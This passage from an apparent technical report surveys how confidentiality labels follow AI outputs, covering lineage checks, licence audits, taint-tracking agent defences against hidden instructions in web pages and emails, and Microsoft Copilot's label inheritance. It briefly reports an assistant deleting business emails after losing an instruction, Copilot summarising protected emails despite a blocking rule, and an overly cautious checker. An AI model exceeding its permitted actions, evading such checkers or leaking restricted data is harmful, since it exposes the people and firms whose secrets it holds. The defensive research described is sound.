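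A more detailed method traces each output sentence separately. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) searches each input document for the passage whose words best match the sentence, then uses embeddings to choose the closest of these passages. It assigns that passage's recorded sources to the sentence, multiplies their confidence by the similarity, and attributes the remainder to the model's own knowledge. For example, a sentence with a similarity of 0.8 to a web page that the agent has just fetched would be attributed 0.8 to the page and 0.2 to the model.

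The method correctly identified whether a sentence came from the user's prompt, a web page or the model itself in 66% to 79% of cases across text from three models. The test used 63 to 70 sentences per model, all from answers to the same ten questions in Chinese. Telling a prompt from a web page is probably easier than telling a merger memo from the board minutes about the same merger. Asking the model for its sources doesn't solve the problem, because it generates citations like any other text and they can be wrong.

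Hou and colleagues built the system mainly to investigate mistakes and to clear stale material from an agent's context, where a rough answer is useful. An investigator can start from a probable source and check it by hand. They describe a reported incident in which an assistant deleted business emails after software shortened its context and dropped the instruction not to delete anything.

Attribution errors do more harm when permissions depend on them. If software gave Carla a summary whenever attribution failed to find the memo, each miss could disclose restricted information. Confidence also falls when one derivative is made from another. With a similarity of 0.8 at each step, confidence falls to about 0.51 after three steps, even though the offer price is still just as secret.

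### The Analytical Memory Unit

When an agent answers a question by querying a database, parsing becomes possible again because the database computes the result from a query the model wrote. In *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance*, Sangaraju and Vissa (2026) use this parsing to control what agents in different departments can reuse from a shared memory.

In their example, a Finance agent combines a table of personal data, including customers' incomes, with a table of transactions. It finds 12,400 high-value customers and saves a list of their ID numbers. The list contains no incomes and has no sensitivity tag. A Marketing agent then asks for "high-value customers". A memory that checks only the stored content and its tags returns the list, although Marketing has no permission to read incomes. Marketing could use the list to infer which customers are likely to have high incomes.

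Sangaraju and Vissa store each result as an *Analytical Memory Unit*, which contains the value, its name, the department that produced it, a time and its lineage. The lineage lists every step of the calculation with the table, the columns Cᵢ that the step touched and the filter it applied. From this the software computes the set of sensitive columns behind the result a,

S(a) = (C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₖ) ∩ 𝒮,

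where 𝒮 is the organisation's register of sensitive columns. Department d may have the result only if S(a) ⊆ P(d), where P(d) is the set of columns it may read. For the customer list S(a) = {income}, so Finance can reuse it and Marketing cannot.

After a refusal, the software tries older results with the same name. If none passes, the Marketing agent runs a new query on columns it may read and saves the result. The company then has two lists called "high-value customers", which may use different definitions. The software therefore stores a fingerprint of how it obtained each result and raises an alert when two results with the same name have different fingerprints.

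This check applies the strictest-label rule to columns, but only to registered ones. If nobody has registered income as sensitive, the list passes the check.

Two of the experiments simulated three systems: one with no memory, one with a shared memory that checks content, and one with the lineage check. One experiment used five invented tables, and the other was modelled on TPC-H, a standard database benchmark with eight tables. A leak occurred when a department received a result it had no permission to compute.

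| Simulated database | Leak rate, content check | Leak rate, lineage check | Reuse, content check | Reuse, lineage check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five invented tables | 18.8% | 0% | 95.8% | 82.6% |
| TPC-H, eight tables | 25.5% | 0% | 95.8% | 81.5% |

Sangaraju and Vissa say that the zeros follow from their proof, which assumes complete lineage, and that the leak rates depend on the mix of requests they simulated. A more informative result is that agents had to run about 13 or 14 more queries per 100 requests.

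A third simulation dropped the assumption of complete lineage. When the software recorded only half of the columns in each step, the leak rate was 16.3% with the invented tables, not much better than checking content alone, and 10.3% with TPC-H. The simulation measured no leaks once completeness reached 75% for the invented tables and 90% for TPC-H, where queries spread sensitive columns over more steps. Sangaraju and Vissa recommend at least 90%. That figure may not carry over to a real database, because gaps in real lineage records are not spread evenly. A parser that can't expand a particular view will miss the same columns every time, and those may include a sensitive column such as income.

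They also tried the design with a real agent on Northwind, a small sample database about a fictional trading company. A parser between the agent and the database extracted the lineage, so the agent didn't have to report it. There were no leaks in nine exchanges, some of which used prepared queries. This shows that the parts work together, but nine exchanges are too few to estimate a leak rate.

The parser does not fully handle views, stored procedures and deeply nested aliases. The system treats a result as maximally sensitive when extraction fails, so Sangaraju and Vissa argue that these gaps would only make it refuse too much. But a query on a view called "customer summary" may parse without any error. The record would then contain the view's name instead of the underlying income column, and the check could approve the result.

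They consider inference through undeclared features the most important threat that the design leaves open. Suppose an analyst has calculated a risk score from income and saved it as an ordinary column. A result based on the score passes the check unless someone has recorded where the score came from. The check also does not stop a department from combining several permitted results to work out a forbidden value.

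An agent that also reads documents creates another gap. If it takes a threshold from the merger memo and puts the number into a query, the parser records the query's columns but not the memo. Sound lineage would also have to cover the context in which the model wrote the query. Shared memories that hold ordinary text need a different design because they have no columns to check.

### Licences that disappear along the way

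Outsiders can't easily measure how often labels disappear from private company files. Public AI datasets and models offer a rough substitute, because many come with a licence and some licences impose conditions on anything made from the item. Publishers normally choose the licence label. But a licence is not a secrecy label, and it is unclear whether some data licences are enforceable. Audits of these licences therefore show whether a marking survived, but not whether anyone broke the law.

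The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and lawyers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets in an early large audit (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023, *The Data Provenance Initiative*). It found that popular hosting sites gave no licence for over 70% of the datasets. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models and data, 66% of the licences it analysed were in a different category of permitted use from the one the original author had chosen, and the site's version was often more permissive.

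In a follow-up that also examined the sources of the text, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that non-commercial licences covered 21% of the text in their sample, but 99.8% of the text had at least one source with a non-commercial restriction. This was often because a company's AI model had generated the text under terms that forbid using the output to compete. In *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) conclude that nobody can assess a dataset's legal risk from its own licence, and that tracing how people have redistributed the dataset is essential.

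Researchers at Queen's University in Canada have since followed licences from datasets through models to applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) covered 232,270 complete chains from dataset to application, 62.3% of which included at least one item with no declared licence. In the chains with a licence at every stage, each category of licence with substantial conditions reached the application less than 7% of the time. "Sharealike" licences, which require derivatives to keep the same terms, reached the application in 739 of 15,678 cases.

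The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, used by 1,656 applications in the study, has a permissive Apache licence. Its page lists 21 training datasets, of which nine have no declared licence and three have sharealike terms. A developer who checks only the model's licence would not find this out.

Permissive licences seem to be preserved much more often, with 95.1% still present at the application. Much of this may be coincidence, since permissive licences are the usual choice and a developer who never looked upstream would often pick a matching one. Notices are a better test because a developer has to copy them deliberately. Even permissive licences require anyone redistributing an item to keep its copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined cases where the upstream item had a proper licence text and notice. Only 27.59% of models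 kept the dataset's notice, and 5.75% of applications kept the model's.

These audits can follow only documented chains. Developers declare the training data for just 7.1% of models on Hugging Face, and it is unclear whether licence handling is better or worse for the rest. Existing records can also be wrong. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) compared the records in a large collection of code for training models with an independent index of where code first appeared. For code that several projects had reused, the two disagreed about the original project in more than 60% of cases.

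Company labels should fare better than this, since an employer can control the software and discipline staff who remove a marking. Still, most of the licence conflicts appear to have been avoidable. The 2025 audit by Jewitt and colleagues included a prototype that checks an application's licence against those of its components. The prototype could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts it found in applications.

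## Carrying labels through a running agent

An agent can email the offer price to Carla seconds after it reads the merger memo, so working out the summary's label from the lineage record the next day is too late. Software has to track the label while the agent works and check it before the agent sends anything out.

It can do this because a language model can't open a file or send an email by itself. The model writes a request to use a *tool*, such as a function that reads files. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the context. Every incoming file and outgoing email therefore passes through code outside the model, and that code can check it.

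### From the memo to an email

Security engineers call the method *taint tracking*. Software marks data when it enters a program and carries the mark along to everything the program computes from it. FIDES, the agent system that Microsoft researchers present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, does this for each message, tool call and tool result. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to summarise the memo and the price list and to email the summary to Carla:

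1. The software labels Ana's request as public, which is the default in FIDES. At this point anyone may read the context.
2. The model requests the memo. The file tool returns the text with its label, which allows only Ana and Ben to read it. The context takes the join, so its readers are now Ana and Ben.
3. The model requests the price list, which Carla may also read. The context's readers are still Ana and Ben, because they are the only people on both lists.
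4. The model writes the summary and requests an email to Carla. Whatever the model writes gets the label of the context, so only Ana and Ben may read the summary.
5. Before running the email tool, the software checks whether {recipients} ⊆ {readers of the text}. Carla is not in {Ana, Ben}, so the email does not go out.

The same email to Ben would pass, but an email to Carla would not, even if it left out the offer price, because the join does not depend on the email's text.

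Some tools read and send in a single call, and for these the check in step 5 can come too early. If the company has a tool that fetches a file and emails it, the context may still be labeled public when the model requests the call. A check against the current label would pass, and the memo would go to Carla. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that computes the label the context would have after the call and compares the recipients with that label. The system checks again when the result comes back, since a tool may return something other than what its developer declared.

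A company also has to decide when the recipient check applies. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses the same policies as the FIDES tests. An agent may send a message if the recipients are allowed to read it, or if the agent decided to send it while its context contained only trusted material, since the user must then have intended the message. This rule suits a defence against outsiders who hide instructions in web pages and emails, but it would let Ana's email through, because her request and the company's memo are both trusted. To catch Ana's mistake, the company would have to require every message to pass the recipient check.

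### One secret document restricts the whole session

After the refusal, Ana asks the assistant to tell Carla that Thursday's meeting has moved. The memo is still in the context, so Ana and Ben are still the context's only permitted readers, and the software blocks this email too. This is label creep within one conversation. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that an agent can't clear such a refusal by reading anything else.

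The FIDES researchers measured how much this reduces task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, a simple agent completed 99% of the banking tasks and 93% of the Slack tasks. Adding taint tracking and policy checks reduced these figures to 38% and 20%. Completion of travel tasks did not fall, because the policies let many travel tools run even after the agent had read untrusted data. AgentDojo mainly tests how agents handle untrusted data rather than secrets, but labels for both spread through a context in the same way.

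### Keeping the memo out of the context

FIDES fixes this by keeping the memo out of the context of the model that plans the work. When a tool returns something with a stricter label than the context has, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can use that name in later requests, and the software fills in the content when it runs the tool. If Ana wants the memo sent to Ben, the planning model can arrange this without seeing the text.

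For a summary, some model has to read the memo. FIDES gives this job to a separate model that has no tools and can't see the rest of the conversation. Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed this division in 2023 as the "Dual LLM" pattern. Ana's request now goes as follows:

1. The file tool returns the memo and the price list, and the software stores them as #memo and #prices.
2. The planning model asks the isolated model to summarise #memo and #prices. The software stores the answer as #summary, with the join of their labels.
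3. The planning model requests an email to Carla containing #summary. The software blocks it, because only Ana and Ben may read #summary.
4. Ana asks for the email about Thursday's meeting. The planning model's context is still public, so this one goes out.

The summary is as restricted as before, but the rest of the session is not.

This works as long as the planning model doesn't need the memo's contents. If Ana asks the assistant to follow the memo's recommendations, the planning model can open the variable, but its context then takes the memo's label. The planning model can instead send the isolated model a yes-or-no question. FIDES records in the label that the answer can carry only one bit, and a company can decide to treat such small answers more leniently, which amounts to a limited release of information from the memo.

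CaMeL, another system built on Willison's pattern, is stricter about this. As *SPA* describes it, the planning model turns the user's request into a program before any tool runs, and never sees the values the program produces. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool checks that record against its own policy. These policies can express rules that a ranking of labels can't, but the protection then depends on how well each policy is written.

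APPA gets a similar result by copying the conversation into a branch, where the agent reads the memo. The branch starts with the main conversation's label, because otherwise an agent could remove a restriction by starting a branch. The main conversation keeps its old label if the agent discards the branch, but takes the join of the two labels as usual if the branch returns a result.

The agent can also return a form with fixed fields, such as a date and a choice from a short list, with no free text. Kravchenko and colleagues point out that checking the form's structure doesn't make its contents public, so the company still has to decide how to label the form. Discarding a branch also doesn't recall an email the agent sent from it.

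### Actions that depend on a secret

An agent's choices can also reveal a secret, as with the meeting invitation that Carla gets only if the memo gives a signing date. Suppose the invitation's text is public and the software holds it in a variable. FIDES labels both the text and the decision to send it, but its recipient check covers only the text, so the agent could still send the invitation.

The FIDES researchers prove that restricted content can't flow directly into an unrestricted place, but they accept that someone who sees which tools the agent uses may still infer something from its choices. They argue that preventing this too would essentially mean banning all publicly visible actions after the agent has read anything secret.

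SPA deals with such choices by checking a complete plan before any tool runs. The planning model writes the plan in a small language with six kinds of step, including conditions and loops. A checker then goes through the plan and keeps a *program-counter label*, pc, which reflects everything that determined whether the current step would run. When the plan branches on a condition p, the steps inside the branch get

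pc′ = pc ⊔ λ(p),

where λ(p) is the label of the data in the condition. A step that uses the values x₁, …, xₙ then has the label

pc′ ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ).

The condition on the signing date depends on the memo, so pc′ allows only Ana and Ben. The checker rejects the plan because Carla is the recipient. Both outcomes of the condition get the same pc′, since Carla would learn just as much from a message she receives only when there is no signing date. Loops work the same way. If the agent sends one email for each item in a secret list, the number of emails reveals the list's length. Steps after the branch or loop go back to the earlier pc.

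The checker finishes before the agent has opened the memo, so a rejection reveals nothing about what the memo says. But the checker therefore needs the labels in advance, so SPA gives each tool a fixed minimum label for its output. A tool that can open any file in the company would presumably need a label strict enough for the most secret one, which would restrict the price list unnecessarily. If the checker rejects the plan, SPA ends the request, because repeated attempts could let the planning model revise an unsafe plan until it passed.

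### Labels on saved results

If Ana comes back on Tuesday and asks the assistant to send Carla "yesterday's summary", the summary must still have its label. SPA stores each result with its label and a description that includes the result's format, its purpose and the request that produced it. The planning model receives only the description, but it can still write a step that retrieves the summary. The checker then uses the label stored on Monday and rejects the email. This keeps labels attached to results across one user's series of requests, though long-term memory raises further questions about who may search it.

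*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, a system for personal assistants that keeps a register of protected records and their owners. When the agent writes a summary from two of these records, FlowSeal registers the summary as a new record that needs authorisation for both.

FlowSeal is more lenient than the join about outgoing messages. If the agent has read protected records and tries to write to someone whose status is unknown, an isolated language model receives those records and the proposed message, and returns one word, safe or blocked. The email about Thursday's meeting would probably pass, even though the agent had read the memo. The main agent can't skip this check, because separate code runs it on every outgoing call, but the guarantee depends on a language model's judgement. Shim and colleagues state this in their theorem, which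 rules out a leak unless the checker makes a mistake.

They also replaced the checker with a rule that blocked every message to an unknown recipient. The agent then completed none of the harmless tasks, because all recipients in the simulation were unknown and the owners of the records ignored requests for permission. When they let every message through, the agent completed 79% of the tasks but leaked 25% of the private items in one type of attack. With the checker, it completed 72% and leaked 0.5%.

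### Task success, leakage and cost

Each research team chose its own benchmark, model and point of comparison, so the rows below can't be used to rank the systems. The first figure in each pair is for the protected agent.

| System | Benchmark and model | Compared with | Tasks completed | Attacks or leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | Simple agent without checks | 50% / 84% | 0 / 152 successful attacks |
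| SPA | AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 nano | SPA without label checks | 29% / 53% | 0% / 0.4% of attacks |
| FlowSeal | SPR, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Privacy instructions in the prompt | 72% / 76% | 0.5% / 32% of private items |
| APPA | Bench-Corp, GPT-5.6 Luna | APPA with an open policy | 88% / 90.5% | 0% / 33% of runs |

The FIDES completion rates are simple averages over the four AgentDojo environments. With checks in place, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than a simple agent under the same checks, and 16 points more with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. GPT-4o often mixed up variable names or failed to use the isolated model when it should have, so newer models may lose fewer completions.

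On AgentDojo, SPA's label checker ended about half of the runs by rejecting the plan, usually because the plan would have used an untrusted result in an action that required trusted data. The checks added little measurable protection because planning in advance had already stopped nearly all the attacks. *SPA* also reports a version of the benchmark that splits each task into two to five requests, where the checks reduced completion from 62.5% to 35.3%. When a request needed a result that an earlier one had saved, the agent retrieved it in about 90% of cases with the checks and 95% without them.

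AgentDojo is less informative about current models than it was about GPT-4o. Kravchenko and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna on its office tasks 160 times without any defence, and no attack succeeded. Each task also has a single goal, so the benchmark rarely tests whether an agent can still do something else after reading a restricted document. FIDES can hide secret data in variables, but its researchers used variables only for untrusted data in these tests.

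The other two benchmarks are closer to Ana's problem. In SPR, one person's assistant holds someone else's private information, and a third person tries to obtain it, for instance by presenting the request as ordinary shared work. Across all of Shim and colleagues' tests, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the private items. It was also too cautious. When the owner was willing to consent, its agent shared the information in only 33% of cases, compared with 61% to 86% for the other defences tested, largely because it asked for consent less often.

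Bench-Corp has 20 office tasks, one of which closely resembles the merger example. The agent must combine a personnel brief and a finance brief about a merger and email the result to the chief financial officer and the controller, but only the chief financial officer may read both briefs. Across three models, APPA completed 88% to 90% of the runs, and none of the 600 attacks succeeded. Removing the branches reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's completion rate from 88% to 56.5%, which is good evidence that much of the benefit comes from keeping the main conversation unrestricted.

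However, Kravchenko and colleagues designed Bench-Corp to exercise APPA's features. On AgentThreatBench, which other developers wrote, APPA completed 64% to 77% of the runs, while unprotected agents completed 83% to 98%. Again, no attack on APPA succeeded in 720 runs.

Of the four systems, only FlowSeal has published figures for the cost and time it adds. A run cost about $0.109, compared with $0.092 for an agent with no defence, and took 37% longer. Most of the extra model calls came from the agent rewriting messages that FlowSeal had blocked. The FIDES paper says that its isolated model adds delay and text to process, but gives no figures.

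Many agents also take up users' time by asking them to approve each consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals needed for the AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed, assuming that the user always agreed. With OpenAI's o3-mini, a simple agent needed about 48 approvals. Taint tracking reduced this to 32, because the agent only had to ask when an action failed the check, and FIDES reduced it to 19.

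Kolluri and colleagues then built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that tells the planning model about the labels and policies so that it can avoid refusals. With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19 approvals and FIDES needed 37, with similar completion rates. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for an untrusted document once, instead of asking them to approve ten actions based on it. They deliberately left out the equivalent for secret documents. They prefer to ask about each message, because whether to share private information depends on the situation.

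### Messages between agents

Many companies divide work among several agents, and a check on outgoing email does not cover the messages those agents send each other. If Ana's assistant passes the memo to a second agent as plain text, the second agent's context starts without the memo's label.

In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured how much private information such messages contain. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and business, half of them without any attack, and ran them on five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When one agent coordinated others, the messages between agents leaked private information in 68.8% of runs and the final output did in 27.2%. When an agent worked alone, its final output leaked in 43.2% of runs. Someone who inspected only the final outputs would therefore conclude that dividing the work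 had improved privacy.

A message counts as a "leak" if it contained at least one private field that the task didn't require. A typical scenario had 29 private fields, and the agents needed three of them. By this definition, an agent that forwards a patient's whole record to a colleague's scheduling agent has leaked it, even if nobody outside the clinic sees it. The 68.8% therefore measures unnecessary sharing rather than disclosure to the wrong people. Still, at that rate, a system that tracks labels only at its edge would lose track of a lot of private data inside.

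### Correct labels and no way around the checker

If the memo's permission list includes Carla by mistake, every check in this section will pass. Researchers mostly avoid this problem by writing the labels themselves. AgentDojo has no labels, so the FIDES team added them. They labeled each email as readable by its sender and recipients, although they acknowledge that people may have shared it more widely.

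Companies also have many files and tools with no label. APPA lets data from these into the context as "unknown" and requires a label only when an action depends on that data. If no approved rule can supply one, the action fails. The rule must be correct, because one that marks a secret file as public will let its contents out.

The checker must also monitor every route by which data can leave. An agent that can run arbitrary commands on a computer might upload a file without using the email tool. Shim and colleagues suggest adding controls in the operating system, since a tool's own software may read or write data that never passes through the checker. Data can also leave through Ana, since the assistant may show her the summary and she can paste it into a message to Carla.

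Labels can also get lost when the agent saves its work. In the formal model behind FIDES, anything a tool writes gets a label at least as strict as the data that went into it. A real file-saving tool applies such a label only if its developer has built it to do so.

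## Summaries and drafts in office software

FIDES, SPA and APPA are research systems, whereas Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, had about 15 million paid seats by February 2026, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Copilot protects derivatives more simply. Before it summarises an encrypted memo for Ana, it checks that she has permission to copy from the memo. When it writes the summary into a document, it gives that document a label taken from the sources.

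### The right to copy

The first check is whether the user has EXTRACT, the usage right required for Copilot to summarise an encrypted file for them. This right is much older than Copilot, and Office displays it as "Copy". A user without it gets only a link to the file and can't use Copilot in Word while the file is open there.

People can easily grant EXTRACT without noticing. When an administrator sets up a label that encrypts, the default permission level is Editor, which Microsoft says includes EXTRACT. For email, the Encrypt-Only option includes EXTRACT, but Do Not Forward doesn't. Whoever encrypts a file holds every right to it, so Copilot can always summarise a memo for the person who encrypted it. If the merger memo's label doesn't encrypt, EXTRACT doesn't limit Copilot.

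The check also has exceptions. An author can give a document the General label, which might not apply encryption, and then restrict it separately with Office's own rights management. Copilot Chat, the conversational part of Copilot, can return text from that document to someone who has VIEW but not EXTRACT. In Microsoft Edge, Copilot can use an encrypted document in the active tab even if the user lacks EXTRACT, unless the company also runs data loss prevention (DLP) there. DLP software blocks certain uses of sensitive content. SharePoint libraries can also be set to forbid copying, but SharePoint adds those usage rights only when someone downloads a file, so Copilot can still summarise the version in the library.

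For its most sensitive files, a company can use Double Key Encryption, which Copilot can't read under any circumstances.

### Which label the new document gets

If Copilot drafts a proposal from a financial analysis labelled Highly Confidential and a competitive brief labelled Confidential, the proposal inherits the Highly Confidential label. Microsoft gives this example in its training material for administrators, which lists Word, PowerPoint and Outlook as the programs that support inheritance.

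The destination may already have a label. Copilot then keeps whichever has the higher priority:

new label = highest of {existing label, label of source 1, …, label of source *n*}.

If Ana has labelled a board update Internal by hand and asks Copilot to add a paragraph based on the memo, the update becomes Highly Confidential. If the update was already Highly Confidential, adding a paragraph from the price list leaves its label unchanged. It makes no difference whether the existing label came from a person, an automatic rule or the default for a document library. This rule is unusually firm, because Microsoft's other automatic labelling doesn't replace a label that someone chose by hand.

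Sometimes Copilot can't apply the label it should. The destination may be read-only, or already encrypted by someone who hasn't given Ana the right to change its label. Administrators may also not have published the label to Ana, in which case she can't use it on anything. In all these cases Copilot doesn't insert the text, which is better than putting the offer price in a document labelled Internal.

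The rule is still weaker than the join, because it picks one label from a single ranking. Ben's summary of the memo and the legal opinion would get the memo's label and encryption settings, so Ana could open it. A company with many project teams, each with its own encrypting label, would often have this problem.

If the inherited label doesn't apply encryption, it doesn't restrict who can open the summary. Ana's summary would be correctly labeled Highly Confidential, but Carla could still open it in a shared folder. Another control has to act on the label, such as a DLP rule that keeps Highly Confidential files out of that folder. Microsoft's *Define Sensitivity Label Inheritance Requirements for AI Outputs* describes inheritance as supplying the classification, and DLP policies and access controls as enforcing it.

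### Where inheritance stops

Some of the documented gaps are inconvenient but safe. A label can let each author choose who may read a file, which Microsoft calls user-defined permissions. Copilot generally can't read such a file unless the user has it open or names it in the request, and even then it won't put the content into a new document. Microsoft doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that the list of readers belongs to the file and not to the label, so putting the same label on a summary wouldn't reproduce the list. The same restriction applies when someone encrypted the source separately from its label.

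In the remaining gaps, the content gets through and the label doesn't.

Labels on *containers*, such as a Teams team or a SharePoint site, don't apply to the items inside. If the merger team's Teams space is labelled Confidential and Ana asks Copilot Chat to summarise last week's channel messages, the answer shows no label because the individual messages have none for it to inherit.

Meetings and chats can have labels of their own, but Copilot doesn't recognise them, so it can't display them, pass them on, or stop a user from copying the chat text into another document. Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels* tells administrators that Copilot's replies in Teams follow the label of the meeting or chat, but Microsoft's newer material says they don't.

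Calendar invitations pass on their labels, but the label applies to the body of the invitation, not to the date, time or recipients. If Ana asks what meetings she has on Monday, the answer has no label, even if it shows that she is meeting a competitor's finance director and two takeover lawyers.

Companies can also connect Copilot to outside systems through plugins and what Microsoft calls Graph connectors. Copilot Chat ignores any labels or encryption on data that arrives this way. Microsoft plays this down because most such data has no labels, although it names its own Power BI reports as an exception. But a customer database without labels can be just as secret as a labelled memo. The guidance on inheritance requirements leaves each organisation to decide how labels should work for agents that use outside sources, and warns that if it doesn't, every development team will decide for itself.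 Labels from other organisations don't work either, so a contract that a law firm marked as secret under its own scheme arrives without a usable label.

The most serious gap is probably in Channel Agent, an assistant that answers questions inside a Teams channel. Suppose the merger memo, encrypted for Ana and Ben, is among the files of a channel that Carla also belongs to. When Ana asks for a summary, Channel Agent checks that she has the EXTRACT right and posts its answer where Carla can read it. It shows the memo's label and would pass it on to a new document, so inheritance works as designed. But Channel Agent doesn't check that everyone who can see the answer is allowed to read the sources, as FIDES does for recipients before sending an email.

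Microsoft warns the person querying Channel Agent of this risk. Administrators can turn the agent off but have few milder options. DLP policies can't stop it from summarising labelled files, and nothing prevents users from copying its answers or another channel's agent from reusing them. Channel Agent also doesn't support information barriers, which some companies use to keep departments apart, for example in a bank that advises both sides of a deal.

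If a summary has the wrong label, the standard audit log only partly helps explain why. It records that Copilot searched for something, but investigators need a separate tool to see the request and the answer. In Teams, the log doesn't record that Copilot used a meeting transcript.

### What changed in 2026

In April, Microsoft's *Sensitivity label inheritance for Teams meeting artifacts* (2026) announced that transcripts, recordings and shared meeting notes would be able to inherit the label of their meeting, with general availability planned for June. The feature is off until an administrator switches it on. The administrator also has to set up the label to cover both meetings and files, and publish that label to the meeting's organiser. Users may be able to override the inherited label. The feature applies to meeting files, so it doesn't help with a summary of a labelled chat.

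A larger change came on July 1, when Copilot began labelling the new files it generates with the highest label found in the data it used. Kusenberg (2026) points out in *Copilot Created the Document* that label inheritance was already a couple of years old. In early 2024, Copilot could draft a Word document from a labelled file and apply that file's label, but whole new files that users asked it to generate didn't automatically inherit one.

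Kusenberg, a consultant on Microsoft's compliance software, tested label inheritance in September with an invented acquisition called Project Atlas. After a long conversation with Copilot about finances, legal findings and integration plans, he asked it for a Word report. The report was labeled Highly Confidential, although he hadn't chosen a label and all the data were made up. Copilot also wrote that the document had kept its classification. Kusenberg rightly doesn't treat that statement as evidence, since a language model produced it, and relies instead on the label Word displayed when he opened the file. He distinguishes this label from the one Copilot shows next to a chat answer, which only informs the user and isn't stored in any file. This was a single successful demonstration, so it doesn't show how often inheritance fails.

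When Copilot can't label a generated file, it notifies the user. Collab365 Spaces' *Copilot-generated files now inherit sensitivity labels* (2026), which also reports this from the release notes, recommends that companies test inheritance with a harmless file before encouraging staff to generate more. The notice is weaker protection than refusing to insert text into an existing document, because it relies on the user to classify the file before sharing it, and some people will dismiss the notice.

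New kinds of output have needed their own fixes. Copilot can turn the documents in a notebook, a collection of material on one subject, into a spoken audio summary. In October, Windows Forum's *Copilot Audio Overview Inherits Strictest Purview Label When Saved to OneDrive* (2026) reported that a recording saved to OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage, would get the strictest label among its sources, while one kept in the notebook would stay unlabelled for now. When employees build an agent from a set of reference files, Microsoft gives the agent the highest label among those files.

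Labelling the files themselves partly works around the container gap. Microsoft's *Doc library default labeling for SharePoint Online and Copilot* describes a default label that a library's owner can set. SharePoint applies it to the Office and PDF files in the library, and Copilot's output can then inherit the label from them. Files that predate the default and haven't been edited since can still be unlabelled. Redmond (2026), in *Auto-Label Policy puts Sensitivity Labels on Files at Rest*, describes a new policy that finds and labels these older files. Redmond calls it a good idea, but each organisation can have only one such policy, and it covers at most ten sites.

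### Confidential emails that Copilot should have ignored

A company may not want Copilot to process certain files at all, whatever label the result would have. It can write a DLP rule that excludes everything labelled Confidential. During 2026 Microsoft extended these rules to labelled files in all storage locations, including a user's own computer, according to Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026). A setting on the label itself can also stop Office from sending a file's content to Copilot. This setting is easy to miss because, as Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026) explains, administrators can reach it only through PowerShell, not the usual web portal.

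On January 21, 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled Confidential despite a DLP rule against it. Microsoft published an advisory (CW1226324) on February 3 that attributed the problem to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up messages in Outlook's Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders seem to have been unaffected. However, TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that a sent message presumably includes the thread below it, and so other people's emails.

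By February 10 Microsoft was rolling out a fix and expected to finish by its next update on February 24. After the fix arrived, Microsoft 365 for IT Pros tested the rule with a Confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot said it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. The site asked for a public report on whether the fault had always existed or came from a recent change. It also asked how testing had missed the fault, since Sent Items is an obvious folder to try.

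Microsoft replied that nobody had gained access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". Its spokesperson told ITPro, in *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, that the user had written the affected emails. Microsoft said its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact", but conceded that Copilot should have excluded the protected content. The claim that these protections remained intact is hard to reconcile with the advisory. As Windows Central quotes it, Copilot was summarising labelled messages although "a DLP policy is configured".

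The reply addresses the fear that Carla could have used Copilot to read Ana's mail, but not the reason for the rule. Ana was always allowed to read her own email about the offer price. The company had decided that Copilot should make no derivative of it, because a summary is a separate text that can end up in places the email never would. Underhill (2026) writes in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* that Copilot processed content that organisations had expected to keep out of automated processing.

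This was a failure to block an input, which label inheritance wouldn't have prevented. The emails were correctly labelled throughout, but the software failed to act on the label. Inheritance fails when Copilot is allowed to read the source but the new document doesn't get the source's label. Until July 2026, that was normal behaviour for generated files, not a bug. Testing only whether Copilot refuses Confidential emails wouldn't show a company whether the files Copilot writes have the right labels.

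Both protections need a label on the source. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a planned DLP control that would keep unlabelled files and emails out of answers from Copilot Cowork, another part of the product, if they have already been classified as sensitive. Microsoft estimates that the control will arrive in January 2027.

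### Google Workspace and Slack

Google's Gemini assistant in Gmail, Docs and Drive also limits its input to files that the person asking may open. The closest equivalent to withholding EXTRACT is a Drive setting that stops a file's viewers from downloading, printing or copying it. Google told administrators in 2025 that Gemini wouldn't use such a file to answer those viewers. Gemini also couldn't read files that a company had encrypted with its own keys.

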